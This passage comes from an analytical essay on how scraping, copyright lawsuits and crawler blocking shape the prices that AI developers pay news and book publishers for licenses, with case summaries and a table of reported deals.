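In Shapiro's model, as in the formula above, the parties always make a deal. This roughly matches what happens in patent lawsuits, about 97% of which end in a settlement, according to Shapiro. But the result depends on both sides having the same estimate of who would win in court.

If each side is optimistic about its own case, there may be no price that both would accept. Suppose that damages would be 100, and that the publisher's chance of winning is 60% by its own estimate and 20% by the developer's. The publisher expects 60 in damages and will not accept less than 55. The developer expects to owe only 20 and will not pay more than 45. If damages would be 50 instead, the publisher would accept anything above 25 and the developer would pay up to 35, so they could make a deal. They can agree only if the gap between their estimates of expected damages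 is no larger than the gains from agreement, which are 30 here. Large damages can therefore raise the price of a license and also make it harder to reach a deal.

A publisher and a developer can still make a deal when they are uncertain how a court would rule. If both think the publisher has a 40% chance of winning, they can use that number to set a price, and if they dislike risk, both have another reason to settle. A deal is harder to reach when they read the law differently, which is easy to do with fair use. Dai and colleagues point to two courts that reached different results on very similar facts about pirated books, so each side can cite the ruling it prefers.

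A deal with one publisher may also affect a developer's lawsuits with others. *Representative Litigation Settlement Agreements in Artificial Intelligence Copyright Infringement Disputes* (2026) argues that a large settlement weakens the fair use defense by helping to show that a market for training text exists. If so, a developer should count the effect on other cases as a cost of signing. A cost of 10 would lower the price in the example from 30 to 25, and a cost of more than 30 would rule out a deal. Burns and colleagues observe that AI companies tend to present their payments to publishers as voluntary support for the industry, and this cost may be one reason they do so.

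Small publishers often have no legal or licensing staff (Fagan 2026), so the cost of negotiating is a further obstacle for them. Scraping makes this worse. Suppose an archive is worth $1,000 to a developer, and its use would cost the publisher $100 in lost readers. If the developer couldn't scrape, the gains from agreement would be $900, which might pay for a simple contract. If it can get 80% of the value by scraping and the publisher can't sue, the gains are only $200. An hour or two of legal work could use them up, leaving the publisher with no deal and no payment. Gans (2026), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, goes further and assumes that developers use too many works to negotiate with copyright holders at all. That assumption is too strong for large publishers, some of which have signed licenses, but it seems fair for most small websites.

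### Text that the developer already has

Many developers have already scraped the text they are negotiating over. Burns and colleagues note that a developer has usually trained its current models on a publisher's work by the time the two sign a deal. This changes the example in two ways.

First, a developer that has already scraped the text can no longer avoid damages by choosing not to. If the parties negotiate before the copying, the price returns to 55 once expected damages reach 75, because the developer would rather go without the text than scrape it. If they negotiate afterwards, the price keeps rising with expected damages. With expected damages of 100 and the other numbers unchanged, the price is 110, which is more than the license is worth. The developer pays it because the deal also settles the publisher's claim for past copying. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay $1.5 billion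 to settle claims over pirated books, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). But when expected damages are below 75, the timing of the negotiation makes no difference, since the developer would have scraped the text anyway. Lemley and Shapiro find the same for weak patents, where a company gains nothing by learning of the patent before it designs its product.

Second, the publisher has less left to sell. If the developer already has a complete copy, s is 1 and a license to the same text adds only permission. With the other numbers unchanged, the price equals expected damages, so a publisher with expected damages of 20 gets 20 and one that cannot sue gets nothing. A small publisher should therefore expect very little for an archive that developers already have in full.

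The publisher can still try to keep crawlers away from its new articles. Suppose it cannot sue, but a good paywall reduces the value of scraping to a developer from 80% to 20% of the license's value. The price rises from 10 to 40, although the publisher's legal position is no better.

Reddit is in a similar position, since it doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and could not sue AI companies for copying them. It has still made deals with Google and OpenAI, which ProMarket interprets as payments for access more than for copyright. If a publisher can't afford lawyers, blocking crawlers may do more to raise the price it gets than a stronger copyright law would.

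## How credible is the threat to scrape?

A developer will carry out a threat to scrape only if the text is worth more to it than the damages and legal costs it expects. After the rulings of 2025 and 2026, an American developer faces fairly little legal risk from training on books it has bought, but a lot from downloading books from a pirate library. The risk of training on news articles is less clear, because the judge in the largest case about them was still considering the question in early November 2026.

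Developers have to expect lawsuits. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) cites a count of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies by the end of March 2026. Copyright owners filed eight more in November, according to *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026* (Harfield, 2026).

### American rulings on training

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. According to the Authors Guild, a writers' organization, the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites and had also bought and scanned millions of printed ones. Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Landmark Ruling on AI Copyright*. He held that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because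 each scan replaced a printed copy that Anthropic threw away, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was infringement.

Anthropic settled the piracy claims before a trial on damages, and a second judge gave final approval in July 2026. The company will pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, according to ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). The judge disagreed with class members who thought this was too little. The Korea Times' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls the settlement the largest known in an American copyright case. The payment per book is four times the statutory minimum of $750, but only 2% of the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement.

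For a book publisher, the part of the ruling that Anthropic won may matter more than the settlement. If a printed book costs $20 and scanning it costs a few dollars more, a developer that follows Alsup's reasoning can train on the book for under $30 without a license. A publisher that wants $500 for a training license then has to offer something extra, such as clean files or permission to display extracts. Alsup's decision doesn't bind other judges, so the developer still takes some legal risk.

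Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books, which it had taken from pirate libraries. Chhabria found the use highly transformative, meaning it served a very different purpose from the original. According to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), he said the authors therefore had to win decisively on market harm, and they had offered no evidence of it.

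This victory was narrower than it looks. Dai and colleagues point out that Chhabria took care to say that a better factual record could have reversed the result. He was most interested in market dilution, the idea that large numbers of AI-written books could reduce an author's sales even if none of them copied the author's sentences. Alsup had rejected the same idea. A future plaintiff before a judge like Chhabria would have a reasonable chance of winning, but would probably have to pay economists to measure lost sales, an added cost that large publishers can bear more easily.

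Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that in June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal, arguing that judges had already reached different answers.

The first American appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled against the developer. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a legal database whose editors write headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points in a judge's opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered legal questions. It paid a contractor for about 25,000 training memos, and the contractor's writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions in them. In September 2026 three judges of the Third Circuit upheld a ruling that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) reasoned in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence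 Inc* that Ross aspired to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's material for a highly similar purpose.

Copyright owners and their critics read the decision differently. The Copyright Alliance, which represents owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Unlike a chatbot, Ross's product wrote nothing itself and only returned passages from judges' opinions.

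The decision probably matters most for retrieval. A model trained on thousands of novels doesn't obviously replace any one of them, but a chatbot that answers questions about this morning's news does much the same job as a newspaper. The Third Circuit's rulings bind federal courts in only three states and the U.S. Virgin Islands, but one of those states is Delaware, where many technology companies are incorporated and publishers may therefore be able to sue them.

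A lawsuit can also put a small developer out of business, regardless of who wins. Ross closed in 2021, more than five years before the appeal was over, and blamed the cost of the case.

### Why the source of a copy can matter more than training

Fair use applies to particular acts of copying, so even if training on a book is fair use, downloading and storing it may not be. Judge Alsup doubted that any later use could excuse piracy. In a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), he called pirating books that were otherwise available "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the developer used the copies for training and immediately discarded them. He didn't need to rely on that view to decide the case, because Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding never to train on them again.

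Piracy is also easier to prove than harm to a market, because proving it doesn't require estimating how a chatbot affected the sales of 482,000 different books. A developer's records may list the files it downloaded, and the court can use the same list to identify which copyright owners belong in a class action (a lawsuit on behalf of many people with similar claims).

Meta won on training but is still in court over how it got the books. It used BitTorrent, where people who download a file usually upload pieces of it to others at the same time. The authors suing Meta say that this distributed their books, which is a separate right from copying. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* recounts Meta's reply that uploading was an inherent part of the process and therefore shared in the fair use purpose. Three publishing companies have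 brought related suits. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026) reports that on October 19, 2026, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download the pirate collections. Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of such data that it later deleted.

Developers can avoid liability for piracy in future by buying their copies, so the Anthropic settlement is a better guide to what a publisher can collect for past piracy than to what it could charge for a new license.

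News publishers can't rely directly on the piracy rulings, because a crawler that copies an article from an open website gets it from the publisher's own server, which sends the same page to any reader. Whether that copying is lawful depends much more on what the developer does with the article.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined its suit with about a dozen others before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. The parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide the fair use question without a trial, and on November 6 he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*. OpenAI and Microsoft maintain that their models learn from the articles rather than reproduce them, while the publishers argue that the companies copied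 the articles without a license and that the copying results in competing products.

The federal government has taken the developers' side. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reports that the government told Judge Stein that training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. The White House had already said in March that it considers training fair use, while leaving the question to the courts. Stein doesn't have to follow either view, but they may well lead developers to lower their estimate of the publishers' chances in court.

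*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, that supports neither side. The foundation argues that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably isn't. If Stein agreed, publishers would lose most of their legal leverage over archives and gain some over fresh articles.

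The publishers claim infringement of 10.8 million works, so even a small chance of losing could be expensive for the developer. The table shows expected damages at the minimum of $750 per work, assuming the publishers registered all the works in time. The second column shows expected damages if the court treats each newspaper issue of 100 articles as a compilation, and therefore as one work.

| Publishers' chance of winning | Each article counts as a work | Each issue counts as a work |
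|---|---|---|
| 10% | $810 million | $8.1 million |
| 40% | $3.24 billion | $32.4 million |

How Stein counts the works could therefore matter more than a fourfold difference in the chance of winning. The news plaintiffs ask for damages for each article. In its complaint, the Times also asked for the destruction of models that contain its work, which could cost OpenAI more than the damages.

### Courts outside the United States

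In Germany, a developer can be liable for material its model has memorized. GEMA, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs that ChatGPT could reproduce in response to simple prompts. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich held that the model contained copies of the lyrics and that the European exception for text and data mining did not cover them. The court also held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers. The decision was open to appeal.

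GEMA's argument works best for text that appears many times in a model's training data. Song lyrics appear on hundreds of websites, but a report of a council meeting may appear on only one, so a local newspaper would struggle to show that any model had memorized its articles.

The High Court in London reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same month. Getty Images, a photo agency, had sued Stability AI over an image generator. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. It still argued that the finished model was an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this argument because the model did not store Getty's pictures, but she later allowed Getty to appeal that ruling. Getty also won a small part of its trademark claim. On the judge's reading of the law,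 a developer can avoid British copyright claims over training by training its models elsewhere.

Unlike those two cases, *Like Company v. Google* concerns an AI system that summarizes the news. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complained that Google's chatbot had given users the substance of one of its articles. In April 2025 a Hungarian court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether such an answer legally counts as making the article available to the public, whether training copies the text, and whether the mining exception applies. The Court of Justice's interpretation binds national courts in all 27 member states, so this case could affect European publishers' bargaining position more than the Munich one.

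### How well do blocks work?

Publishers now routinely block AI crawlers. The Reuters Institute found that at the end of 2023, 48% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers through robots.txt, and 24% blocked Google's AI crawler. Two years later, the marketing firm BuzzStream checked 100 leading British and American news sites and found that 79% blocked at least one crawler that collects text for training, and 71% blocked at least one that fetches text for answers. The two studies used different samples, so comparing them doesn't give an exact measure of growth.

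Crawlers often ignore these requests. TollBit estimated that 13% of AI bots' requests to its customers' sites in the second quarter of 2025 went to pages that the sites had asked them not to visit in robots.txt, up from 3% two quarters earlier. TollBit sells protection against bots, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, and it can count only the bots it recognizes. Part of the rise may also reflect a disagreement about what robots.txt covers. Some developers don't apply it when a user asks for a particular page, because they think the program is then acting more like a browser than a crawler.

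Cloudflare, which carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, checks each request before it reaches the publisher's server and can refuse those it identifies as coming from AI crawlers. In July 2025 it began blocking these crawlers by default for new customers. At the same time it started testing pay per crawl, a system that answers a crawler's request with a price and delivers the page only if the crawler pays.

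A toll works only if crawlers identify themselves and have no free way to get the page. Blocking may therefore help a publisher more than the toll. Neil Vogel, the head of the magazine publisher People Inc., said in September 2025 that AI companies had approached it to discuss deals after it started blocking their crawlers through Cloudflare. But People Inc. is very large, and AI companies may not approach a small publisher that blocks the same crawlers.

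A technical barrier can also improve a publisher's legal position. American law separately forbids getting around a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, with statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act. In December 2025 Judge Stein dismissed such a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis against OpenAI, because a robots.txt file is only a request that crawlers stay away and doesn't control access.

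Reddit's suit against Perplexity, an AI search company, concerns barriers stronger than robots.txt. Reddit alleges that Perplexity obtained Reddit users' posts through outside companies that collected them from Google's search results. A judge found it plausible that Perplexity conspired to bypass access controls and refused to dismiss the case, which only allows it to proceed (Tobitt, 2026, *News generative AI deals revealed*). If Reddit wins, a website could collect damages for text whose copyright it doesn't own, and the developer might not be able to rely on fair use. A publisher that now depends on robots.txt would then have a good reason to pay for a stronger barrier.

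### The special case of Google

Most AI developers send publishers few readers, so publishers have little reason to let them crawl their sites for free. Cloudflare compared how many pages each company's crawlers fetched in June 2025 with how many visitors the company sent back. The ratio was about 14 to 1 for Google, 1,700 to 1 for OpenAI and 73,000 to 1 for Anthropic. The last two figures are probably too high, because visits from a phone app often don't show where the reader came from. Even if Anthropic actually sent ten times as many visitors, it would still have fetched 7,300 pages for each one.

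Google is different because publishers need its search engine. Google uses the same crawler for ordinary search results and for AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear above those results. A publisher can add a line to robots.txt that keeps its text out of training for Google's Gemini models, but this doesn't affect AI Overviews. To stay out of AI Overviews, a publisher has to either leave Google Search or forbid Google to show extracts, which also removes the extract from its ordinary search listing.

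Suppose a newspaper earns $100,000 a year from readers who arrive through Google, and AI Overviews would reduce this by $20,000. Leaving Google Search would cost the newspaper the remaining $80,000. Google knows that the newspaper won't leave, so it doesn't need to pay for the summaries. Google is in a stronger position than a developer that scrapes, because the newspaper lets Google's crawler in.

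The summaries do seem to draw readers away from publishers. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of searches with an AI summary and 15% of searches without one. People may ask different questions when they want a quick answer, so this comparison may overstate or understate the effect by an unknown amount. Dai and colleagues cite better evidence from a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), which also found that AI Overviews divert traffic from the publishers they summarize.

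In October 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority set rules for Google's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed requiring Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI Overviews and similar features while remaining in ordinary search. The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' content for AI answers without paying them properly, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up search traffic. At the start of 2026 the UK rule was still a proposal, and the Commission had made no finding against Google.

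A separate opt-out would let the newspaper in the example refuse without losing its $80,000, but the newspaper still might not recover the $20,000. If ten newspapers report the same resignation and one opts out, Google can summarize the other nine, and the reader still has no need to click. The right to refuse is worth more to a publisher with exclusive reporting, or to a group of publishers that refuse together.

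### What blocking costs the publisher

Blocking other developers' crawlers may also reduce a publisher's readership. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compared news sites that began blocking AI crawlers with similar sites that did not, before and after the change. Among large publishers, blocking reduced total traffic by 23%. Some of the lost traffic came from the bots themselves, but the drop was still 14% in data on human browsing.

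That is a surprisingly large effect, given how few visitors AI companies appear to send. Some readers may see a newspaper's name in a chatbot's answer and later go directly to its site, which leaves no referral in the data. Publishers may also start blocking when they already expect to lose readers, in which case some or all of the decline would have happened anyway. The study's design reduces this problem but can't rule it out. The result is specific to large publishers, so a small newspaper wouldn't necessarily lose 14% of its readers.

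If the estimate is even roughly right, the threat to block is weaker. After talks fail, a publisher would gain from blocking only if it kept more readers from switching to chatbots than it lost by becoming less visible. In the earlier example of a publisher that cannot sue, a good barrier raised the price from 10 to 40. If the barrier also cost the publisher 20 in lost readers for as long as there was no deal, the price would rise only to 30. The developer might also doubt that the publisher would keep the barrier up. Publishers that already block don't face this doubt, because the developer can see that they are willing to accept the loss of readers.

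### Which publishers can fight back?

The New York Times Company spent $10.8 million on its AI lawsuits in 2024. Few newspapers could pay that, but they can share the cost. Tobitt reports that more than 30 local newspaper companies, which own 400 titles, have sued OpenAI and Microsoft. If their case cost as much as the Times's, each title's share would be $27,000 a year. Suing jointly also makes newspapers' legal threat more credible, because a developer can't wait for one small newspaper to run out of money.

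In a class action, the lawyers usually bear the cost until they win. The court in the Anthropic case awarded them $101 million, or roughly $210 per book, and Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports that two firms left out of the award are appealing. Owners benefited only if they had registered their books in time. Partly because of this requirement and duplicate files, seven million downloads led to payments for only 482,000 books. Many newspapers have never registered their online articles, but since 2024 the Copyright Office has let news websites register a month of updates together, so a small publisher can now obtain a claim to statutory damages quite cheaply.

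Publishers that rely on subscriptions can block crawlers most easily, because their articles are already behind a login and they lose little advertising revenue when casual readers stay away. A free site that depends on search traffic has much more to lose. News agencies face a different problem because their customers publish the same stories on hundreds of websites, and a crawler can copy them from any one that is open.

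Publishers have trouble protecting old archives, whether by blocking scrapers or by suing. Blocking does not affect the copies that developers already have, and the time to sue over those copies may be running out. US copyright owners have three years to sue. Many courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it, but a publisher would struggle to argue in 2026 that it did not know about AI training. Each new act of copying can start a new claim, but a developer that trains on an archive it copied years ago can cite the fair use precedents most favorable to developers.

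Fresh news is better protected, because a developer can't rely on old copies. A developer that gets past a publisher's block makes a new copy, with its own deadline for a lawsuit, and uses it to answer questions that readers would otherwise have taken to the publisher. That kind of direct competition counted against Ross. But copyright protects only the wording. Once a rival newspaper has confirmed a story and put it on an open page, a developer can get the facts there, often within the hour.

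## What do the signed deals pay, and is scraping the reason?

News Corp, the best-paid news publisher on record, gets about $50 million a year from OpenAI and up to $50 million a year from Meta. Together, that is roughly 1% of its revenue. Most publishers get far less, or nothing. The threat of scraping probably explains part of why payments are low, especially for old archives. But developers also pay for speed and reliability that scraping can't provide, and they keep so many contracts secret that nobody can say how much each reason matters.

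### Known payments

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) collected 73 public deals for all kinds of data, 57 of which disclosed no sum. Most figures for publishers come from the press. Press Gazette, a British trade magazine, keeps a list of news deals. Rob Kelly, who used to sell magazine articles to databases such as LexisNexis, gives some terms in Media & the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* and discusses others in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). Quartz (2026) covers academic publishers, and the Columbia Journalism Review describes an early deal with Google. After seeing an internal company document, Cochez (2026) reported the newest large sum, 40 million euros from Google to the Belgian newspaper group Mediahuis, in *Mediahuis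 ontving via geheime deal 40 miljoen euro van Google*.

| Publisher and developer | Date | Payment | Has a party confirmed the sum? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | More than $250 million over five years | No | Press Gazette |
| News Corp and Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year for at least three years | No | Press Gazette |
| News Corp and Google | 2024 | $5–6 million a year | No | CJR |
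| New York Times and Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | No | Press Gazette |
| New York Times and Google | By 2023 | $100 million | No | The Media Copilot |
| Mediahuis and Google | Reported November 2026 | €40 million | Apparently, but its purpose is in dispute | Cochez |
| Axel Springer and OpenAI | December 2023 | $25 million, partly a one-off fee for training | No | Media & the Machine |
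| Dotdash Meredith and OpenAI | May 2024 | At least $16 million a year | In part | Media & the Machine |
| Informa and Microsoft | May 2024 | More than $10 million, then three annual payments | Yes | Press Gazette |
| Wiley and an unnamed company | Fiscal 2024 | $23 million | Yes | Quartz |
| HarperCollins and Microsoft | November 2024 | $5,000 per book, half of it for the author | No | Oderinwale and Kazlauskas |
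| Reddit and Google | February 2024 | About $60 million a year | Only a total for all its deals | Press Gazette |

These sums aren't strictly comparable. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas note that OpenAI pays News Corp partly in credits for its own services, which probably cost OpenAI less than their face value. Meta's $50 million is a maximum. The figure for Dotdash Meredith, now called People Inc., fits what an executive of its parent company said: licensing revenue rose by about $4.1 million in one quarter, mostly because of OpenAI.

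Nobody disputes the €40 million figure, but Cochez and Mediahuis disagree about what the money is for. According to Cochez (2026), in *Mediahuis doet waarheid over deal met Google geweld aan*, the Mediahuis document describes it as compensation for copyright infringement by AI bots. Mediahuis replied that it pays only for the use of its journalism in Google News Showcase, a free news service. Cochez says this contradicts the document. If Mediahuis is right, the payment reveals almost nothing about the price of an AI license.

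### Payments compared with revenue and word counts

News Corp's revenue was $2.28 billion in one quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's payment to News Corp comes to $12.5 million a quarter, about 0.5% of that revenue. Adding the maximum payment from Meta raises the share to 1.1%. Amazon's payment to the New York Times equals nearly 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue.

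Licensing matters more to profits, because a publisher that has already paid its reporters can license their articles at little extra cost. Kelly calls the money "gravy". If the two licenses cost News Corp nothing to fulfill, they would bring in up to $25 million a quarter before tax, compared with net income of $215 million in one quarter of 2026. That is a useful addition, but much less than Kelly once implied. In Media & the Machine's *5 Takeaways from the AI Content Licensing Deals I'm Tracking*, he put the OpenAI deal at 2.5 times News Corp's net income over five years. That would make five years of net income $100 million, less than half of what the company earned in that one quarter.

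Reddit does better by this measure. The Information reported in 2024 that Reddit expected to earn more than $66 million that year, or about 6% of its revenue, from licensing its users' posts to AI developers.

The price per word is harder to estimate. Matthew Sag, a law professor, calculates in ProMarket that the New York Times would need about 316,000 years to write the 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) that Meta used to train Llama 3. At that rate, the Times publishes about 47 million tokens a year, or roughly 36 million words, so Amazon pays about 60 cents per new word, or about $600 for a 1,000-word article. But if the license also covers everything the Times has published since 1851, and the paper always wrote at the same rate, Amazon pays only a third of a cent per word per year.

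By comparison, HarperCollins's $5,000 is about six cents per word for an 80,000-word book. Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper, is suing the AI search company Perplexity for ¥16,500 (about £83) per article over 119,467 articles, though a court might award less.

### The undisclosed deals of late 2026

Developers signed several more deals in the last months of 2026 without disclosing the price. *CNN Strikes Multiyear AI Content Deal With Google* (Katz, 2026) reports that CNN agreed in October to let Google make wider use of its journalism for several years, for payment. *Reach signs Google AI partnership for UK and Irish news content* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a deal in which the British newspaper group Reach gave Google "enhanced content rights".

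Anthropic, which had no known license with a news publisher, bought election polling data from the Associated Press just before the American midterms in November. Ehsan, relying on an Adweek report, says it is unclear whether the deal included election results or the AP's archive.

Condé Nast, the publisher of Vogue and the New Yorker, signed an AI licensing deal with Meta. The deal became known because Condé Nast's chief executive mentioned it at an internal meeting of about 5,000 people before he left the company (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Apple has offered partnerships to more than 20 news organizations, some of them local, to bring their journalism to Siri users. Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers* gives no financial terms.

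### Who gets no deal

OpenAI appears to sign one license per country, usually with the largest publisher, according to the Reuters Institute's *When it comes to AI companies, publishers have been picking one of two options*. Google signs a few more, while Amazon and Microsoft are trying marketplaces. A country's second-largest newspaper may therefore be unable to sell to OpenAI at any price.

Payments shrink quickly below the largest deals. In 2024 the press reported that OpenAI was offering news organizations between $1 million and $5 million a year to train on their content. Google was paying a few independent publishers five-figure sums a year to try out an AI platform. Future, a British magazine company, described its payment from OpenAI as "not financially material".

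Small publishers more often get only a promise of future revenue. More than 500 publications have signed up with ProRata, a start-up that offers publishers half of the revenue from answers based on their articles. As far as Kelly knew in September 2026, ProRata hadn't paid them yet. He thinks medium-sized publishers are in the hardest position, because they lack the lawyers of the largest companies, while the smallest mostly want to be discovered.

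Some publishers try to negotiate and fail. DPCMO, which represents Danish publishers, took OpenAI to court in February 2026. It said OpenAI had declined to negotiate meaningfully and then refused to talk to a mediator appointed by the Danish government.

A publisher missing from public lists might still have a private deal. In Media & the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), Kelly counted 91 public deals and reported a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. That would mean at least 4,500 private deals. Many of those may cover images or music, but even a tenth of that number would make the public list a small sample.

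### Licenses that follow lawsuits

The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that the company bypassed the newspaper's barriers every day and asking for the destruction of models that used its articles. Nine months later, Folha and the internet company UOL announced a license with OpenAI that covers training (Christofoletti, 2026, *Acordo de UOL e Folha com OpenAI é boa notícia pra quem?*). In August 2026, Folha sued Perplexity over unpaid use of its articles (Meio & Mensagem, 2026, *Folha abre processo contra a Perplexity AI*).

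Outsiders can't tell whether Folha's lawsuit raised the price of its license with OpenAI, because they don't have a figure for the license. The scraping formula predicts a higher price for a publisher with a credible legal threat, and a lawsuit shows that the publisher is willing to pay for lawyers. But OpenAI might well have chosen Folha without the suit, since it is one of the largest newspapers in Brazil.

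Other publishers sue one developer and license to another. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 and signed with Amazon in 2025. Kelly believes the Times sued early because it had already learned from its deal with Google what its articles were worth. CNN signed with Meta in December 2025 and sued Perplexity the following May, after the two failed to agree on terms. CNN said companies that refuse a license will have to pay damages instead, and that "There is no free option." CNN presumably meant this for other developers too.

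Ehsan observes that no publisher had sued Anthropic over news and that it had signed no news licenses before the AP deal, whereas OpenAI faces about a dozen claims and has signed more public deals than any other developer. This fits the idea that developers pay to avoid lawsuits. It also fits the simpler explanation that OpenAI's chatbot is very popular and therefore attracts both lawsuits and publishers who want to sell licenses.

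### Four explanations and what they predict

The prices have three plausible explanations besides the threat of scraping. One publisher's text may add very little to a large model. A few large buyers may have monopsony power. And developers may be paying mainly for services, such as a fast and reliable feed, rather than for the text itself. The table shows what one would expect if each explanation were the main one.

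| Explanation | Archive or live news? | After a ruling that training is fair use | Large or small publishers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of scraping | Copied archives are cheap, while new text behind a good barrier costs more | Training licenses get cheaper | Those that can sue or block get more |
| Small contribution to the model | Ordinary archives are cheap, while specialized ones cost more | No change | Those with more distinctive text get more |
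| Monopsony power | Both are cheap until more buyers arrive | Little change | Those with close substitutes get least |
| Payment for services | Live feeds cost more | No change | Those with the best feeds get more |

All four explanations are compatible with cheap archives, so the low price of an archive can't by itself show that scraping is responsible.

### What one publisher's text adds to a model

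Sag argues that any single book or post contributes approximately nothing to a large model. A large collection such as Condé Nast's is worth something, but not much compared with the whole web. By his calculation, one year of the New York Times would supply about 0.0003% of Llama 3's training text. At the same rate, 175 years would supply less than 0.06%.

According to Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, a model's performance improves with the amount of training text by a power law, typically with an exponent between 0.3 and 0.5. If the Times's articles were only as useful as average web text, then by a rough estimate, removing all 175 years of them would raise the part of the model's error that depends on the amount of text by less than 0.03%.

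The price Amazon pays for Times articles can't reflect quantity alone. At the same 60 cents a word, licensing all of Llama 3's training text would cost about $7 trillion a year. Times articles are surely better than average web text, but Michael Weinberg, who thinks training is fair use, says large publishers get more than their text contributes because they can sue AI companies and put public pressure on them. If he is right, scraping may have raised the prices the largest publishers get, since a developer that never copied anything would have no lawsuit to fear.

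Sag's argument works less well for many publishers at once. Suppose ten newspapers cover the same events. Losing one would cost a developer $1 million, because it would still have the other nine, but losing all ten would cost it $50 million. If they negotiated separately, the newspapers could expect at most $10 million in total, even if each had all the bargaining power. The price of each license would then be a poor guide to the newspapers' value as a group.

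Experiments that leave text out of training support Sag on general knowledge, but less so on specialized subjects. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan and colleagues trained small models with and without text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling. Leaving the text out made almost no difference to general knowledge, but excluding major publishers made the models worse at biomedicine.

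*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (De la Rosa et al., 2024) reports a similar experiment in Norwegian. Training on newspapers and books improved the models overall, though fiction may have made them worse. Newspapers probably matter more in a language with so much less text on the web. Both experiments used models far smaller than today's best, and neither measured what a newspaper adds when a chatbot looks up the news.

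Prices for academic text fit these results. Wiley followed its $23 million deal with another for $21 million. Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI in one year, more than OpenAI pays News Corp. But academic publishers also keep much of their text behind paywalls, which make it harder to scrape, so their prices would also be high if scraping lowers prices. Pirate libraries weaken that protection, since they hold many textbooks and journal articles.

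### Archives and live news

Deals have moved from training toward live access. Kelly counted two deals for live access or attribution in 2023, 11 in 2024 and 18 in 2025, and he projected 34 for 2026. The vast majority of announced deals in 2024 included training, but by September 2026 training was the emphasis in only 40% to 50%.

The threat of scraping could produce this shift, since a developer that has already copied an archive has little reason to buy it. The publisher may then take whatever it can get. Media Operator's *The Economics of an AI Future Doesn’t Work for Publishers* describes with some sympathy the reasoning that a small payment is better than none if AI companies are going to take the articles anyway.

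A growing demand for services could produce the same shift. Sag points out that even a developer with no copyright worries may prefer a direct feed, because changes to a website can easily break a scraping program. An executive at People Inc. likewise says in Digiday's *People Inc.’s Jon Roberts on the AI licensing boom* that what the company supplies to AI labs is "faster to get at than crawling".

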